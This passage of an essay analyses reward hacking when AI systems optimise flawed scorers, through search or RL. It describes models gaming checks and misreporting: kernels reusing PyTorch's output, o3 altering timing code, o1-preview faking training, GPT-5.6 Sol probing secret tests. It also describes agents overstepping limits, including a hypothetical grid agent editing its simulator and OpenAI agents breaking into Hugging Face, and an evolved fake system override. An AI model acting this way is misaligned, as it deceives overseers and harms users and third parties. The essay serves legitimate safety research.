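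The large percentage for the vision transformer needs careful interpretation, because the researchers had trained this program for only 563 GPU-days and it needed about 32,768 visits to play at the level of top human players. Most of the adversary's training had gone into learning to beat KataGo. Its additional training against the transformer took about 400 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training. Even without that additional training, the adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer. The blind spot therefore doesn't come from convolution alone. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, since a program that mostly plays against its own style may rarely encounter such positions.

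Search and adversarial training worked better together against some attacks. The separately trained adversary won most games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4% at 4,096 visits. The gift attack also quickly became less effective with more search. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these defences, guessed that both attacks delay the collapse just long enough that the network fails to predict it. If so, deeper search would be the natural remedy.

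Deeper search wasn't enough to protect Go programs from the strongest cyclic adversaries. Tseng and colleagues measured how fast a program's win rate rises as it searches more, both against an adversary and against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. None of the defended programs improved as fast against its strongest adversary as against its own copy. They also cite work on a network that combines convolution with a transformer, which resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a plain convolutional network but remained vulnerable. Their own tests end with KataGo as of May 2024, so they don't show whether later versions have closed the gap.

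Other Go programs have such flaws too. The original cyclic adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. At DeepMind, Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits this copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so the attack on KataGo is stronger evidence about superhuman play.

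### How far the comparison carries over to language models

In these games an outside opponent looks for the flaw, and the cyclic adversary needed about a million training games to exploit it reliably. A search over responses has no such opponent and finds only the exploits that the base model happens to write. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. A 72% loss rate against a trained adversary is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary search would go wrong, though the comparison is closer when a user chooses prompts to provoke a mistake.

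The adversary's training resembles the method that search is supposed to replace. It used reinforcement learning against a frozen, flawed evaluator, and FAR AI's researchers worried about the same situation when a model trains against a reward model. Finding the passing flaw took about a thousandth of KataGo's training compute, which supports the view that reinforcement learning is good at finding an evaluator's mistakes. However, the adversary's reward was the true result of the game, and it gained from KataGo's errors only because KataGo acted on them.

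Another difference makes search over responses look worse than search in Go. KataGo's search can reach the end of a game, where the rules determine the result and the network's errors no longer matter. A search over ordinary text ends with a finished response, which is scored by the same fallible reward model. Searching longer doesn't correct that model's errors, so even a flaw as shallow as KataGo's passing flaw could survive. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, provided that the final check is sound.

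KataGo's search also considers the opponent's best replies, which tends to lower its estimate of an overrated position. Best-of-n and beam search look only for high scores and don't try to refute candidates. Developers could add a critic that does, but it would miss the same mistakes as the reward model if it shared the same blind spot.

KataGo trains its move probabilities to match the results of its own searches, so an evaluator's mistake can affect which moves the network later proposes. Plain best-of-n avoids this problem, but repeatedly distilling the selected responses into the model brings it back.

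Experiments on language models also give some support to using extra computation as a defence. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. This made the models harder to mislead across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, without any training on those attacks. It helped much less when the rules left it unclear whether a request was acceptable. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't settle what the writer of an ambiguous rule intended. The models in this study also reasoned to a single answer rather than picking among many by a reward model's score, so the result doesn't show that a larger best-of-n would be safer.

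## Search systems in use: program search, self-revision and agents

Developers already run searches that leave model weights unchanged, and some have published accounts of the exploits these searches found. The accounts cover computer programs, mathematical constructions and essays.

### A kernel that did no work

A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on an Nvidia graphics processor. A faster kernel makes an AI model cheaper to run, but few engineers can write good ones. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that writes them automatically. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested it on KernelBench, a public set of 250 neural-network operations written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Once the system has one working kernel for an operation, it repeats this loop:

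1. Show several language models up to five correct kernels from earlier rounds, ordered from slowest to fastest.
2. Have the models write four new kernels.
3. Run each new kernel and compare its output with PyTorch's.
4. Time the kernels whose output matches, and add them to the pool.

The proxy score is the measured speed-up of any kernel that passes the comparison, and the true score is the speed-up of a kernel that really performs the operation. The system reportedly matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 operations. The median speed-up on those operations was 1.52 times, and a few kernels ran at least 50 times as fast.

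The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* explains one of the exploits. The evaluation program ran PyTorch's version first, which left the correct answer in memory. It then ran the new kernel, which reused that memory for its output without computing anything. The comparison found the correct answer there, so the kernel passed. A search for speed ranks such a kernel above every kernel that computes the answer, because skipping the computation takes less time.

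Lange and colleagues had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code, but they missed the exploit until a Twitter user pointed it out after the release. They say it affected a small percentage of cases, and they repaired the evaluation program. Outside analysts failed to confirm Sakana AI's claimed speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

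The memory trick wasn't the only problem. Seven months later Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with known flaws, it fell to 1.49 times. In some of the flawed tasks the output hardly varies, so a kernel can skip most of the computation and still pass. Some kernels got fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times this way. (The excluded tasks may have had some real speed-ups too, so not all of the difference is necessarily fake.)

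Lange and colleagues also compared their search with Kevin-32B, a model that other researchers had trained by RL to write kernels. The search's reported speed-ups across all 200 tasks were much larger, but Lange and colleagues found that these came largely from loopholes. The two systems used different models and probably different amounts of computation, and the comparison doesn't show how much of Kevin-32B's speed-up was real. Still, the search seems to have gained more from a flawed scorer than the RL-trained model did.

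Their replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and measures time in several ways. The search still found real improvements of up to 2.5 times on this benchmark. KernelBench's tests have also been revised. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common exploits, such as calling PyTorch's existing operations instead of writing a kernel, and gives guidance on whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

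### How a search can build on an exploit

The np bound assumes that every draw comes from the same unchanged distribution. Sakana's loop breaks this assumption because its prompts contain the best kernels found so far. If an exploit passes the comparison, it appears in later prompts as the fastest example, and the models can copy or refine it.

Suppose an exploit needs two unusual changes, each of which appears independently in 1% of proposals. One proposal in 10,000 has both, so 40 independent draws include a complete exploit about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose the change needed first raises the score on its own, and all later proposals keep it. Then 40 successive proposals reach the complete exploit about 6% of the time. The models' weights don't change, but the search has a feedback loop like the one in RL.

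An exploit can also outlast the search without changing any weights, because Sakana's system archives kernels and shows them to the models as examples for related operations. The company also published about 30,000 kernels, more than 17,000 of them marked as correct, and suggested using them to fine-tune other models. This form of distillation could transfer any exploits among them into a model's weights.

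### Loopholes in mathematics

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to 67 mathematical problems. The system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite the better ones, and scores the results with a user-supplied evaluator. In its usual mode, each program is itself a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. It may try millions of objects in that time.

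The np bound gives little protection here because the language model's probabilities limit which programs it writes but don't directly limit which objects those programs find. A model might never write out 50,000 numbers that exploit a flaw in an evaluator, but it readily writes ordinary hill-climbing programs, which will move towards such numbers if the evaluator scores them highly.

The team's earliest attempt shows how a loophole arises. The problem asks for a non-negative function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

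( smallest value of ∫ f(x)·f(x+t) dx for t from 0 to 1 ) / ( ∫ f(x) dx )²

The upper integral measures how much f overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by t. Mathematicians already knew of a function that scores about 0.37 and had proved that none can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve proposed functions directly, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the numerical method.

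An invented example shows how a related gap can produce such a score. Suppose f equals 1 from 0 to 2. The overlap is smallest at a shift of t = 1, where the ratio is 1/4. If the interval is divided into cells of width 0.01 and f is kept at 1 only in the first tenth of each cell, and is 0 elsewhere, the area under f falls to 0.2. The overlap at t = 1 falls to 0.1, so the ratio there is 0.1/0.2² = 2.5. At a shift of half a cell, the strips don't overlap, so the true score is 0. But an evaluator that tries only shifts in multiples of 0.01 reports 2.5, about six times the proven maximum.

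Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions with bounded heights and a fixed step width if they tried the problem again. This restriction rules out strips narrower than a step. It also makes the overlap change linearly between multiples of the step width, so checking those multiples is enough to find its smallest value. They had used this setup on neighbouring problems, where it improved all the earlier bounds.

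In a problem about points at equal distances from one another, the evaluator accepted distances that agreed up to a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve placed many points in almost the same spot, where the differences in distance fell within that error. Exact arithmetic closes this loophole. In the problem of finding the largest sofa that fits round a corner, the team closed a loophole by counting only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move. The search then rediscovered the best known shape.

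Using a language model inside the evaluator opened another loophole. In one logic puzzle, a cheaper model played characters who might lie. The search evolved a question that began with a fake system override ordering the model to tell the truth, and this question got a perfect score.

Despite these difficulties, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A mathematical construction is also easier to verify than a piece of advice, because anyone can check it without trusting the score that led to it. For example, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, and the final check was a proof that the approximate coordinates could be made exact.

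These cases don't show how often search exploits a scorer, because people publish the exploits they notice, and an unnoticed exploit looks like a success. The cases also have no matched RL run for comparison.

In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI examined agents that repeatedly revise code using feedback from running it. In 73.8% of their experiments on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design tasks, the proxy score rose but performance on the real task didn't. These figures may include more than tricks like Sakana's memory exploit, since code that fits the test inputs too closely would also count. The researchers also tested having the agent criticise its own work, either at random moments or after a large jump in the proxy score.

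### Revising an essay for a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop in which feedback came from a language model instead of from running a program. The loop started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played two roles under different instructions. As judge, it scored the essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and as author, it rewrote the essay. The loop ran five times.

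The researchers also varied whether each role could see one past round of the exchange or three. The four combinations gave 92 sequences of essays per model. Twenty-three paid annotators, most with a background in the humanities, marked the essays with the same rubric. Three of them read each essay, and none read two essays from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks for the revised essays rose well above the annotators' marks, although the two sets had been similar for the original essays. By the last round, the annotators' marks were falling while the judge's stayed high. The annotators and the judge agreed on steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were also too high, but the annotators' marks rose in the later rounds.

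The published GPT-3.5 example shows how little the text had to change. The judge gave five marks out of ten, which add up as follows:

| Version | Change from the previous version | Judge's total out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 29 |
| Revision 1 | Most sentences reworded, same events | 38 |
| Revision 2 | A few words in the opening, two sentences added at the end | 43 |
| Revision 3 | None | 40 |

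The three-point drop for an unchanged essay also shows how noisy the marks were, so a single sequence like this can't establish the trend.

Most of the inflation seems to come from the conversation rather than the essays. When Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to a fresh copy of the judge that hadn't seen the exchange, its marks stayed close to the annotators'. The inflation was clear when both roles saw one past round and larger when both saw three, but it was not statistically significant when one role saw one round and the other saw three. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

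The judge's standards seem to drift during this search, unlike the fixed scorer in best-of-n. The loop also has no selection step, because the author revises the latest version even if an earlier one scored higher. A developer could therefore remove much of the score inflation by having a fresh judge mark each version, though a longer search could still exploit the fresh judge's mistakes.

### When the model has already learned to cheat

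The argument for search assumes a benign base model, but Sakana's system may not have had one. Two of the models that wrote its kernels, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which learn partly by RL on tasks with automatic checks. Earlier training, as well as the search, may therefore have contributed to the memory exploit.

Nearly all the examples in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* come from models with extensive RL training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the program copy a reference model and add random noise to its weights to make it look as if it had been trained. The post suggests that RL makes models more persistent and more willing to try unusual solutions, and that flawed training tasks may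 reward cheating directly. It also considers a simpler explanation, that older models weren't capable enough to carry out such exploits, and says the link with RL still needs to be measured across many settings.

METR also found that o3, a later OpenAI model, tried to exploit the scoring in between 1% and 2% of all its attempts at two sets of tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* notes that this was especially common on the research-engineering tasks. In one of these, o3 had to write a fast kernel and could read the scoring code. It worked inside AIDE, a program that has a model draft, test and revise solutions. Its solution copied the reference program's output, and a comment in the code called this a "cheating route". This failed because of a bug, which o3 fixed in the next round. After further rounds, o3 altered the time measurement so that it could record any speed.

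*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three coding agents and observed explicit exploits by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

A higher rate of exploits makes even a small search risky. Suppose a model writes an exploit with probability p on each attempt, and every exploit scores higher than any honest solution. Best-of-n then returns an exploit with these probabilities:

| Draws | p = 0.01% | p = 5% |
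|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 56% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |

For 16 draws, the np bound caps the chance of at least one exploit at 0.16% if the rate per draw is 0.01%, and at 80% if the rate is 5%. That chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 draws at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one.

The rate p at which attempts pass dishonestly also matters when the scorer only accepts or rejects. If the model solves the task honestly in 2% of attempts and the search returns the first passing solution, that solution is honest 99.5% of the time when p is 0.01%, but only 29% when p is 5%. Drawing more attempts doesn't change either percentage.

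Exploits can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

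| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and a figure over 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Based on other evidence, METR believed that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

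The figures don't give a value for p, and METR wasn't comparing search with training. But a search guided only by a task's own tests has no separate way to detect cheating, so it would count cheating in the most generous of these three ways and return the solutions that METR's standard method marks as failures.

Developers may be able to lower p without retraining the model, since METR believes that cheating rates also depend on the prompts and the task's exact wording. It is harder to confirm that p is low. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and warns that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

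## The argument that the weakness is structural

Sakana's system searched over kernels, AlphaEvolve searched over programs and KataGo searched over moves, and all three sometimes chose something their evaluators had overrated. One explanation blames the scores and treats the choice of method as secondary. On this view, a developer who replaces training with search only postpones the trouble:

1. A search ranks responses by the proxy score.
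2. The proxy score is wrong about some responses.
3. A stronger search reaches rarer responses with higher scores.
4. Among the highest-scoring responses, overrated ones are over-represented.
5. So changing the optimiser changes when exploits appear, but not whether the objective rewards them.

The objective clearly rewards exploits. If the automatic scorer gives the flattering response C a 9 and the correct response A a 7, any method that raises the score will favor C. But search might start selecting exploits after a few more draws, or only after more draws than anyone will ever make. That depends on the size of the scorer's errors, what the base model writes, and which responses score highest.

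### What the steps assume

The argument also applies to most of the cautious searches. A search that subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity still ranks responses by a score, and the adjusted score is another proxy with its own mistakes. Those mistakes may be rarer or harder to reach, so the penalty can be well worth having, but the same five steps apply.

An error matters only if it is large enough to change which response wins. "Pasta comes in many shapes" deserves a 2. If the scorer gave it a 6, response A, with its 7, would still beat it whenever the search drew both. A larger search is more likely to draw A, so it protects against an error of this size.

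The base model also has to write the exploit before best-of-n can select it. Suppose an exploit is one particular string of 50 tokens, and the base model gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. The model would write that string about once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts, so best-of-n will practically never return it. RL or tree search might still find it if the first few tokens already raised the score, because both can build up an exploit gradually. So whether an exploit appears in practice can depend on the choice of optimiser.

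Step 4 holds for almost any imperfect score, but it doesn't imply that more search does harm. Overrated responses are concentrated at the top of the ranking even when the errors are pure noise, yet in the earlier illustration with independent normal errors, the selected response still improved on average with every extra draw. More search lowers the true score only if the responses at the very top are worse than those a little lower down. The exploits in that illustration had this effect because they made up 0.1% of all responses, but 5.6% of those scoring above 3, 83% of those above 5 and 99% of those above 6. The maths problem that Huang and colleagues examined had no such exploits at the top of the largest reward model's ranking.

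### How accurate a safe proxy must be

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy (a rule for acting) raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward, and "unhackable" if no such change exists.

In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The numbers are the rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

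| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No set of rooms has a higher proxy reward and a lower true one |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms together on the proxy |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy, but are worth only 2.5 against 3 |

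Leaving out details is safe in the first and third rows and unsafe in the other two, but a designer who doesn't know the true rewards can't tell which row applies.

The condition becomes far stricter if the policy may also choose at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only unhackable proxies are then constant proxies, which are useless, and proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. A proxy can rank the individual responses correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 9 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 10. A model that always gives the middle response has a true score of 9 and a proxy score of 1. Switching to a coin toss between the worst and best responses raises the average proxy score to 5 but lowers the average true score to 5.

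Best-of-n never makes that move. If the proxy ranks responses correctly, an extra draw either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with a better one, so the average true score can't fall. The ideal RL formula is also safe here, because it always shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses. The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that an optimiser would make it. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict test because RL often produces behaviour that nobody predicted. They acknowledge that it is conservative and that hackable proxies might be safe under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive".

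For any finite list of policies, some non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable. Best-of-1 to best-of-64 is such a list, but this doesn't establish whether a particular reward model is safe on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares a reference policy with the policy that maximises a corrected proxy. It proves that if the new policy has the higher proxy reward, its true reward is no lower than the reference policy's. That is close to what a developer wants to know, but the result applies only to those two policies.

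Experiments with flawed rewards don't suggest that harm is inevitable. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who built misleading proxies by hand for several environments. Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as "auxiliaries to policy learning, rather than specifications that should be optimized". Best-of-n sampling with a small n and a good base model arguably uses the reward model as an auxiliary, but a search over thousands of responses relies on it much more.

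### Optimisers far stronger than best-of-n

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and finds whatever policy maximises the proxy. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would do less damage because it would struggle to get code changes accepted.

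The paper measures how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to prevent such results. It uses three quantities, with 1 as the best possible performance:

- V is the lowest performance that doesn't count as a catastrophe.
- b is the average performance of a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that performance. It is usually close to zero, because such an agent rearranges the world without regard to what people want.
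- a measures how reliably an agent can bring about a chosen outcome. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could produce it if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The largest of these probabilities is a.

If performance is to average at least V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a) · [ V·log₂(V/b) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)) ]

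The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The agent may be unable to bring that outcome about, so the designer needs a list of alternatives. The factor 1/a arises because the agent has to try, on average, about 1/a of them before it finds one it can reach.

With V = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the brackets come to about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would fall far short. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and a reward model starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, which also contains information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive figures by assuming that safe outcomes are far rarer. For the coding agent, an outcome is the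 entire future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Both numbers are rough guesses that nobody has checked by measurement.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout the next day. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, but the clusters are still independent. They argue that the factor 1/a could stay just as large. Real reward models generalise much more than this, though unreliably, and whether the theorem describes a real danger depends largely on how well they generalise.

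The same point is easier to see for a system that only answers questions, a case the paper doesn't discuss. An outcome here is a prompt together with its answer. If a million prompts are equally likely, no policy can produce a given pair with probability above one in a million, so 1/a is a million. Without any generalisation, somebody would have to specify an acceptable answer to every prompt.

Another theorem in the paper supports limited optimisation. However few bits of information the designer supplies, some proxy and some strength of optimisation let the agent do better than one that has no information. The theorem needs only the mild condition that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out not to be. The limited agent maximises the average proxy reward minus a KL penalty, as ordinary penalised RL does, so the theorem doesn't favour search over training. It also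 doesn't show how to find the right strength.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to building any agent whose aim is a high output from a grader, a program or model that evaluates its plans. In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he says the problem is that aim, not planning itself. An agent that cares about making diamonds has no reason to trick its diamond counter, whereas an agent that cares about the count does. Thekind of grader the second agent relies on must be right about every plan the agent might consider, and the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans.

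Best-of-16 looks at only 16 of those plans, and the base model generates them without optimizing for a high score. Turner's objection is therefore much stronger against an agent that searches widely for high-scoring plans than against a small sample. However, critics of his approach have pointed out that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety then depends on how the agent came up with them. The argument for search depends on a benign base model for the same reason. Critics also note that an agent trained to care about diamonds might end up caring about something slightly different, which would move the error from the grader into the agent's values.

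Supporters of the structural view expect the problem to grow. Developers give their optimisers more computation every year, and agents now work for longer in environments that allow more actions, while people still find and close many loopholes one at a time. During training, developers can also query a reward model as often as their computing budget allows, but they can collect new human judgements only as fast as people make them. Developers can use AI to defend against exploits too, for example by training reward models against the policies that exploit them, but someone still has to decide the ambiguous cases.

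### Whether fresh feedback only costs data

All of this assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it with continual feedback. Adam Gleave and a commenter discussed the limits of such feedback below his essay for FAR AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*.

The commenter argued that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model if people keep rating the current model's responses. If the model learns an exploit, people see it in the responses and mark it down, and the updated reward model stops rewarding it. The reward model only has to be right about the texts the model currently writes, not every possible text. On this account, poor robustness only means that people must provide ratings more often. The commenter found that acceptable and expected the number of ratings needed to fall, since larger models seem to learn from fewer.

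Gleave partly agreed. He expected ordinary RLHF to work with enough data, and he thought the worst result would be a model that moves from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not dangerous. But he thought the amount of data needed could be enormous. It might grow linearly if each correction generalises to similar exploits, but it could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits individually. In that case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score everything.

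Gleave also objected that some tasks are too complex for people to judge, and people can't penalise an exploit they don't recognise. He saw one possible solution, which is for a helper model to learn to answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious and pass the case to a more elaborate procedure, such as a debate between AI systems. Detecting such inputs is also an unsolved problem, though he thought it might be easier than making the helper fully robust.

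Work on image recognition gives some support to his pessimism. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a leading defence of the time guaranteed 77.8% accuracy on a standard set of photographs against an attacker who could make only minute changes. When the changes could be three times as large, though still invisible to people, the guarantee fell to 54.6%. The best undefended program reached 91.0% on unaltered photographs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that progress over the past decade was slow even on simple problems like this one, and that the problems researchers now study with language models are harder and less clearly defined. But in that work an attacker can look anywhere for a weakness, while the commenter set a lower standard by requiring the reward model to be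 right only about the current model's own responses.

The ceiling on gains that Aouad and colleagues proved gives a more direct estimate of how many comparisons larger gains would require. The ceiling grows with the square root of log(1 + 2pM), so doubling it requires quadrupling the logarithm. If 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt (p = 0.01), that means increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 5,000 to about 5 billion.

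That ceiling assumes comparisons collected in advance, so it doesn't cover feedback aimed at the current model's exploits. Targeted feedback avoids comparisons of irrelevant responses, but it can still require many comparisons. Someone who compares responses in pairs needs n − 1 comparisons to find the best of n sampled responses, and n grows exponentially with the KL divergence that best-of-n reaches. People can manage with fewer only if judging one response lets them infer something about others. The disagreement between Gleave and the commenter therefore depends mostly on how well corrections generalise, and neither offered measurements.

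The structural argument leaves out one advantage of search. Gleave's essay suggests periodically resetting a model in training to an earlier version and retraining it with the latest reward model, so that the reward model only has to avoid rewarding the same exploit twice. Search gets this benefit without a reset, because its base model never learned the exploit and a corrected scorer takes effect on the next prompt. For this to work, people need to rate the responses that the search selects. In the earlier illustration, the exploit made up 0.1% of the base model's responses but 63% of the winners of best-of-1,000, so a reviewer who read a random sample of the base model's responses would probably miss it.

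### Noise, unfamiliar responses and the wrong target

Whether restraint, caution or more data helps depends on why the scorer is wrong. The scorer may be noisy, meaning that another, equally good scorer would make different errors. It may also misjudge unfamiliar responses because it learned from ordinary ones, as when an automatic scorer gives 10 points to "Great question!" repeated forty times. Finally, the score can measure the wrong thing. If raters prefer responses that agree with them, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also favor agreement.

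| Source of error | Limited search | Pessimistic selection | More data | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Seldom needed, and gives up real gains | Gives up some gains, but protects against rare, huge errors | Helps | Not needed |
| Unfamiliar responses | Helps if the base model rarely writes them | Helps most | Helps if it includes such responses | Not needed |
| Wrong target | Keeps the problem near the base model's own rate | Little help when the bad response looks ordinary | No help if it comes from the same kind of raters | Needed |

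Averaging several independent scorers reduces noise. In the earlier illustration without exploits, best-of-100 gains 1.8 points with one scorer, 2.2 with the average of four, and 2.5 with a perfect one. Scoring a response twice with the same reward model doesn't help, because the model normally gives the same score both times.

Averaging does little to correct the mistake about the forty greetings if the scorers share it. A person would reject the response at a glance, so the commenter's remedy works well for this kind of error. Ten thousand more comparisons between sensible answers might not help, because none of them would include the kind of response the scorer misjudges.

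Flattery is harder to correct, because raters who don't know the physics will approve of response C again. Gleave's worry about tasks that people can't judge also applies here. A developer needs raters who check the facts, or a score based on what happened to the pasta.

Developers can often tell which problem they have by examining the top-scoring responses from a large search. If an independent scorer rates those responses much lower, the original scorer was probably noisy or had a flaw of its own. If several scorers give a high score to a response that a careful person rejects, the scorers share a flaw. If the person also approves and the response still turns out badly, human judgement is itself the wrong target, and developers will learn this only from later results.

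Exact checkers remove a good part of the gap. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so apart from bugs in the program, it makes no random errors and handles a strange proof as reliably as a familiar one. A developer can then search as much as the budget allows without making an invalid proof more likely to pass. But the statement being proved can still be wrong. If someone writes a theorem about whole numbers and accidentally adds a condition that no number meets, a one-line proof is valid, and the search will return it even though it doesn't establish the intended result.

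Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can usually patch a reward once they have seen how it fails, but they worry that the possible failures are too numerous to list in advance. Some recent failures, though, didn't depend on anything obscure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. A language model asked whether this was acceptable would very probably have answered no, so the information needed for a better objective was available, but it evidently had too little influence on what the agents did.
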